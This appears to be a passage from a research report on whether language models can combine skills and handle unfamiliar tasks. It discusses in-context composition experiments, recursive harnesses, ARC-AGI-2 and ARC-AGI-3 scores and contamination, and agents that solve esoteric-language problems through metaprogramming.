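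The experiments also define composition differently. Xu and colleagues count solving problems in sequence as composition, but Sun and colleagues explicitly exclude it. Park and colleagues also criticise Yuan and colleagues for treating composition as mere chaining. Success at chaining therefore does not show that a model could solve OMEGA's problems, some of which seem to need an idea that neither training skill contains. For example, to find the common divisor of two polynomials, a model has to realise that a method for whole numbers also works for polynomials.

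Choosing the next step and passing on its result could also count as a skill. A model would then need to practise it, but could afterwards apply it to new combinations. Data-poor tasks supposedly require general skills like this one, but so far the evidence that it transfers widely is limited. When He and colleagues tested their model on tasks that also needed unfamiliar skills, such as handling points in several dimensions, training on combined tasks helped only modestly.

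### Combining skills from examples in the prompt

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, tested whether models can combine skills when the prompt contains a few examples of each. They used 12 open models, most of them older, and nine combined tasks. In one task, an asterisk before two words means to replace each with its opposite, and a hash sign after them means to swap them. "\* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand", and "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad". The correct answer to "\* Rich Humble #", which uses both symbols, is "Proud Poor".

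More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the single skills usually made the models worse at combining them. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples per skill rose from 2 to 30. The models often carried out only one of the two operations, and did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of that operation. They seemed to copy the operation from examples with similar symbols.

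If a model imitated a random example from a prompt with five combined examples, it would pick a combined one 56% of the time when the prompt also had two examples of each of the two skills, but only 8% of the time when it had 30 of each. The actual drop was much smaller, so the models must have used the symbols to some extent. Writing out the intermediate step in the combined examples did not reliably help, because the models could still match a skill to the wrong step. Liu and colleagues report better results when they also rewrote the single-skill examples as combined ones with a step missing. The rewritten examples show the model where each skill belongs, but the person writing the prompt has to know that already.

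### Letting software do the combining

A harness can do part of the work of combining skills. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a harness called the Recursive Language Model (RLM). The RLM keeps a long input outside the prompt, and the model writes code that cuts the input into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh call of a language model and collects the answers. To count the questions about places in a long list, for example, the code can send 50 questions at a time and add up the counts. A longer list only requires more calls, and each call resembles the model's training data even if the whole task does not.

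In one study, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights was trained on short tasks, with and without harnesses, and tested on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With a recursive language model (RLM) harness, which lets the model call further models, performance on the long versions rose roughly in step with performance on the short ones. The model alone learned the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. Some skills also carried over to other subjects, for example from finding texts with a similar writing style to finding similar mathematics problems. When a short program could solve the whole task, a simpler harness also did well. Calls to further models mattered most when each piece of the task required judgement.

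On eight harder benchmarks, training on the short tasks helped less. The results below are averages for Qwen3.8-27B, a stronger model.

| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 30.5 |
| Model in the RLM harness | 46.1 |
| Harness, with rewards on short tasks | 48.5 |
| Harness, with rewards on artificial tasks | 52.9 |
| Harness, with fine-tuning on worked solutions to artificial tasks | 58.5 |

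The harness alone accounts for more than half of the total improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the artificial tasks after seeing separate examples from each benchmark, and looked for tasks that the same kind of program could solve. The last two rows are therefore weaker evidence about tasks that are new to the developers as well.

The benefit also depends on the model. The 30-billion-weight model averaged 22.6 on its own but only 15.3 in the untrained harness. This somewhat supports Ngo's objection to Drexler that whatever combines narrow services needs broad understanding itself.

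In a final experiment, Zhang and colleagues chained four tasks together so that the model had to solve each one to receive the next. They chose tasks that their fine-tuned model solved 97.5% of the time. If the tasks didn't affect one another, the model should have completed about 90% of the chains, and more with the second attempt the rules allowed, but it completed 55.2%. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness lowered this to 47.2%, but fine-tuning the model to do so raised it to 77.5%. The same fine-tuning reduced the original model's rate from 19.3% to 9.9%, probably because that model could not yet solve the individual tasks reliably.

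## How current systems do on unfamiliar tasks

Because the training data of the leading language models are secret, outsiders need indirect evidence that a task is new to a model.

### Evidence that a task is new

One approach is to keep the test secret. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 fully private puzzles, used for the final scores in the yearly contest, and 120 semi-private ones. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that some of the semi-private puzzles may have leaked, because testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to the company that runs it.

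Keeping test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't make the puzzles unfamiliar. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could get around the secrecy. A model invents puzzles in the public format, solves them, checks the solutions with a program and trains on the reasoning behind the correct ones. After millions of rounds, a private puzzle from the same source may resemble many that the model has already practised. The test would then measure what Chollet calls local generalisation instead of performance on new tasks.

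ARC Prize believes that this has happened, whether by accident or on purpose. Language models receive its puzzles as grids of numbers, and by ARC's own convention 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning used the right colour for each number. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but not that it had seen the private puzzles. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much such familiarity raises scores.

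Researchers can also count how often the material appears in public. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports that GitHub, a website where programmers share code, had 684,596 projects tagged Python and 2,028 tagged Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands. That is a ratio of about 340 to 1. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) counts files instead and puts the ratio at roughly 100,000 to 1. Neither figure measures how much Brainfuck was in a model's training data, and 2,028 projects is far more than most programmers would ever read.

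A third option is to invent new rules. The games in ARC-AGI-3, for example, are meant to differ from existing video games and from one another. As a practical check, the designers consider two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs put end to end.

This check is lenient. Suppose each game needs 500 lines of code, and the two programs have 400 lines in common. A joint program then needs 600 lines, only 40% fewer than the two separate programs' 1,000, so the games pass. If the separate programs are already as short as possible, the joint program can't be shorter than the longer of the two. It can therefore be half their combined length only if all three programs are equally long, so the check would catch little more than near-copies.

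Finally, researchers can test systems on unsolved problems, whose solutions can't be in the training data, but a problem listed as unsolved may already have been solved. Sharma and Chopra cite a project in which an agent based on Google's Gemini worked through 700 conjectures marked as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent produced solutions that seemed to be new for five of them and found published solutions for another eight.

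### Intelligence as efficiency

These tests matter to Chollet because of how he defined intelligence in 2019. On his definition, a system's intelligence is its efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how difficult the generalisation is. Leaving out several weights, his formula averages the following quantity over the tasks:

$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

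Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks. Both start with priors worth 10 units, but one gets 10 units of experience and the other gets 1,990. Chollet's measure divides by priors plus experience, which total 20 for the first system and 2,000 for the second, so the first counts as 100 times as intelligent. Nobody can calculate these values exactly, because Chollet defines them using the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which no general method can find.

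A high score can therefore reflect efficient learning or a lot of practice. Outsiders don't know a commercial model's priors or experience. ARC Prize reports the cost per puzzle, and Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost of a high score on ARC-AGI-1 fell by a factor of 390 in a year, from $4,500 per puzzle for OpenAI's o3 to about $12 for GPT-5.2. But these figures cover only the cost of running the model, and most of a model's experience comes from training.

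ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the definition by measuring experience inside each game. It counts a player's actions and compares them with human results. A system that tries many moves at random scores poorly even if it eventually wins. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so a system can reason for any length of time between moves. The measure also doesn't account for practice on similar games before the test.

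### Two ARC tests and how fast scores rose

ARC-AGI-2 took about 14 months to go from almost impossible for language models to nearly solved. ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
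| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

On ARC-AGI-2, the best models now do better than most people. ARC Prize gives human performance as 100% because at least two people solved each puzzle, but the average participant scored 60%, according to Vahdati and colleagues. In their figures, Gemini 3 Deep Think fell only from about 96% on ARC-AGI-1 to 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, although they interpreted the drop in scores between the two benchmarks as a fundamental weakness in combining rules. GPT-5.6 Sol has since narrowed the gap further.

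ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that require different skills. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that serves as a tutorial. Later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. ARC Prize reports that people can solve all the games, most of them within a few minutes.

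The last two rows of the table show the same model on the same day, run with different harnesses, the software that surrounds the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, because it comes from the standard harness, which is the same for every company. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features for context management, which means deciding how much of the earlier interaction stays available to the model. A single frame of a game has 4,096 cells, so 100 moves produce at least 409,600 cell values, and a model that loses track of them may have to rediscover the rules. Astra scored 37 points higher with OpenAI's features, which shows how much the harness can matter and what the model could do with software designed for it.

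### Whether reasoning depends on knowledge

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, was still limited to the knowledge covered in a model's training. They thought machines that adapt very efficiently and produce groundbreaking innovations were still science fiction.

They cited successes in abstract puzzles, competitive mathematics and competitive programming, all fields with plenty of training material. These successes fit their claim but support it only weakly, since a system that could reason about anything would also succeed in those fields. Failures in fields with little training material would be more informative. They also overstate the contrast with people. People pick up a new puzzle quickly, but even a brilliant chess player cannot reason well about tax law without studying it.

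The first ARC-AGI-3 results supported their claim. Models that did well on ARC-AGI-2 scored below 1% when the format changed. The later results have two possible explanations. Newer models may be better at exploring an unfamiliar game and working out its rules. Or their developers may have trained them on many similar games in the six months after the test appeared, giving them knowledge of this kind of task. Both could be true, and the scores alone are not enough to tell.

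The claim is hard to test if a model's success is the only evidence that it has the relevant knowledge. A fair test needs a separate measure of how well training covered the task. The rarity of a programming language is a rough measure, and the same problems can be set in a common language for comparison.

### Easy problems in strange languages

EsoLang-Bench tests whether models can solve 80 short programming problems in five esoteric languages, which their inventors made strange on purpose. The problems range from adding two whole numbers to finding the longest rising subsequence in a list. The languages are Brainfuck; Befunge-98, whose programs run in any direction across a grid of characters; Whitespace, which is written only with spaces, tabs and line breaks; Shakespeare, whose programs read like plays; and Unlambda, which builds everything from a few basic functions. All five can in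 principle express any program that Python can.

An easy problem can become hard in Brainfuck, whose memory is a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The program `[->+<]` adds the current cell to the next one. It subtracts 1, moves right, adds 1, moves back and repeats until the current cell is zero. But input arrives as characters, so the number 12 comes in as 49 and 50, the codes for "1" and "2". A program that adds any two whole numbers must convert the digits, carry between them, deal with minus signs and avoid going past 255, all of which Python does automatically.

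Sharma and Chopra gave five models the full documentation of each language. A problem counted as solved only if the program passed all six tests. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the best result by any method was 11.2%, from GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, after up to five rounds of revising its program in response to errors. No model solved any problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels in those languages.

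Adding three solved examples to the prompt hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. That figure matches a comparison of the best model in each language. Across all five models, the number of solved problems rose from 26 to 31 out of 2,000, or 0.25 points. By contrast, Sharma and Chopra cite an experiment with Pyth, a compact language derived from Python, in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. This fits the earlier findings that in-context examples helped most when they let a model adapt something it already knew.

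The models failed differently in different languages. Almost none of GPT-5.4's programs in Whitespace and Unlambda were valid. Most of its programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 were valid, but many gave wrong answers. Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to scarcity, arguing that models have not learned even the grammar of the rarest languages, but their own counts don't fit this explanation well. GitHub had 125 projects tagged Whitespace and 86 tagged Befunge-98, yet the models did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace.

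Sharma and Chopra also consider whether scores are low simply because the languages are hard to use. They argue mainly that difficulty alone should not push scores this low, since AI systems have solved Olympiad mathematics and found new algorithms. But several of those systems searched through many candidate solutions with an automatic checker, while most of the models tested on EsoLang-Bench had only one or a few attempts. Sharma and Chopra accept that proving that scarce training data is the cause would take a controlled experiment, such as inventing a small language and varying how much of it a model sees in training.

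### The same problems with a workspace

The follow-up by Sharma and colleagues used the same problems in four of the five languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. This time each model worked as an agent, a system that takes actions with tools until it finishes a task. It could write files, use other programming languages and run its programs any number of times on inputs it chose. It could submit up to three solutions per problem, each checked against six hidden tests. The agent worked through all 80 problems in one session and could reuse anything it had written earlier.

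| Language | GitHub projects | GPT-5.4, one attempt | GPT-5.4, up to five rounds | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 1.2% | – |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% over the four languages. Its success in Whitespace suggests that the earlier score of zero was a poor measure of its ability to understand the language. Whitespace is very hard to write directly because a single wrong space can change the program. The strongest agents therefore wrote a small Python program that turned readable commands into spaces, tabs and line breaks.

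Working as an agent helped some models more than others. The next table also shows results on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark in which models try to fix real problems in popular Python projects.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Brainfuck | Average over four esoteric languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
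| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

The six agents scored within seven points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, but their scores in the esoteric languages spanned 88 points. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 beat GPT-5.4 mini on SWE-bench Verified but did much worse than it in the esoteric languages. Accuracy on familiar tasks is therefore not always a good guide to accuracy on new ones, although six agents are too few to establish a general pattern. The agents also ran in different companies' harnesses, but this probably explains little of the difference, because GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 lost at most two problems out of 80 in Brainfuck or Befunge-98 when Sharma and colleagues moved them to a third harness.

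### Programs that write programs

The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate Brainfuck code instead of writing the code directly, a technique called metaprogramming. Opus 4.6 wrote its first three solutions by hand, but its handwritten 1,884-character program for adding two whole numbers failed. The agent then built a Python library that tracked the memory cells and could add and print decimal numbers. The library produced a 24,500-character program that passed every test, and the agent kept using and extending the library on later problems.

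In another recorded session, Opus 4.6 needed the least common multiple of two numbers. Earlier in the session it had built code for multiplication and for the greatest common divisor, so it planned to compose the two by dividing one number by their greatest common divisor and multiplying the result by the other. Nothing in the prompt suggested metaprogramming, although the models' training may well have included programs that generate other programs.

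Sharma and colleagues banned the generators to find out how much they mattered. GPT-5.4 then solved 29 Brainfuck problems, down from 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27, down from 64. Both models also did much worse in Befunge-98. Python itself was not essential, since GPT-5.4 still solved 77 Brainfuck problems when it had to write its generators in JavaScript and 79 when it had to use Rust.

To enforce the ban, Sharma and colleagues removed the agents' access to the shell, the command line through which the agents ran their own scripts. Some of the drop may come from losing other uses of the shell, such as running test scripts. But the drop was large and the agents had relied heavily on generators, which suggests that metaprogramming was a major reason for their success.

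Generators account for only part of the improvement over EsoLang-Bench. GPT-5.4 solved five Brainfuck problems with up to five rounds of feedback, 29 as an agent without generators, and 79 with them. The increase from five to 29 probably came from some mix of extra test runs, extra submissions and the chance to reuse earlier work.

### Advice and working code

Weaker agents might have failed only because they never thought of using a generator. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three of them written advice based on the strongest agents' work. The advice recommended writing a generator, explained how to represent numbers and listed what to test. In a second condition, the agents also received helper code, but no solutions to the problems.

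| Agent | Language | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The figures are the number of problems solved out of 80. Advice alone made almost no difference, but the helper code brought Sonnet 4.6 level with Opus 4.6 in Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the middling agents knew roughly what to do but couldn't build the tools to do it. Haiku 4.5 couldn't use the tools even when it had them.

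In Brainfuck, the helper code handled memory, decimal arithmetic and printing, which are the main obstacles in problems that would be easy in Python. The improvement therefore shows that Sonnet 4.6 could combine ready-made parts, but not that it had become better at learning an unfamiliar language.

The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain. The helper code there was only a simulator for running programs, which the agents could already do with an interpreter they had. GPT-5.4 mini still went from solving 15 problems to solving 64. Being able to read and change the simulator's code may have helped, but the experiment doesn't establish why the model improved.

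More computation helped only some agents. When Sharma and colleagues raised the limit on test runs per problem from three to 30 and then removed it, Opus 4.6 improved in both languages, while Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom. Opus 4.6 also solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems using about half as much output as Sonnet 4.6, because each further problem took less work once Opus 4.6 had a reusable library.

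### What the two protocols measure

EsoLang-Bench's prompts measure how well a model can write code in an unfamiliar language when it has the documentation but little or no chance to test its work. A person who had to write 24,500 characters of Brainfuck without running any of it would probably fail too. Scores of 0% to 11% are therefore good evidence that the models had not mastered these languages, but weak evidence that they could not solve problems in them by other means.

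The agent protocol measures whether the whole system can produce a correct program by any method. In Brainfuck, much of the successful strategy was to do most of the work in Python, which turned the unfamiliar task into a familiar one. This is a form of transfer, because skill in Python improved performance in a language with little public code. It also required a complete description of the language and an interpreter that returned the result of every run, neither of which would be available in a workplace with unwritten rules and slow feedback.

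The agent results also show that ARC Prize's claim about knowledge is ambiguous. GPT-5.4 succeeded in Brainfuck with little knowledge of it, so the claim looks wrong if Brainfuck is the relevant field. The results are consistent with the claim if the field is programming in general, since the model had a great deal of knowledge about that. But the more broadly the field is defined, the fewer results could contradict the claim. If knowledge of programming is enough for a language with 11 tagged projects, it is already close to what this report has called a general skill, at least within programming.

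Contamination remains possible. Sharma and colleagues had no access to the training data and don't claim that the languages were absent from it. But GPT-5.4 probably hadn't simply memorised the solutions, since it could then have written them down in the first protocol, where it failed. Later models will be harder to judge because the problems and tests are now public. Sharma and Chopra plan to add at least 40 private problems in November 2026 and every six months after that.

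### Problems without a known solution

AI systems have solved some open research problems, which, unlike ARC puzzles or Brainfuck problems, nobody already knew how to solve. Sharma and Chopra cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs through repeated automatic testing. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which they describe as the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. Nobody could have given AlphaEvolve a solved example of that task, but a program could check each proposal exactly.

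Successes like this don't show how often AI systems fail, because researchers are more likely to publish the problems their systems solved. A fixed list of problems avoids this bias. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 previously unsolved mathematical problems, and AI solved two of them, about 3%, in a run with a fixed budget. A larger budget might have produced more solutions. Even two are notable because mathematicians had tried these problems and failed, so the result can't be compared directly with a score on ARC, where people can solve every puzzle.

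Much research has no exact test for whether a result is right. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions from two unpublished machine learning papers, so the answers could not have been public. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Agents get quick feedback when code fails to run, but deciding whether an experiment answers the question takes judgement. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers who have already answered a question in their own way may judge a different answer strictly.
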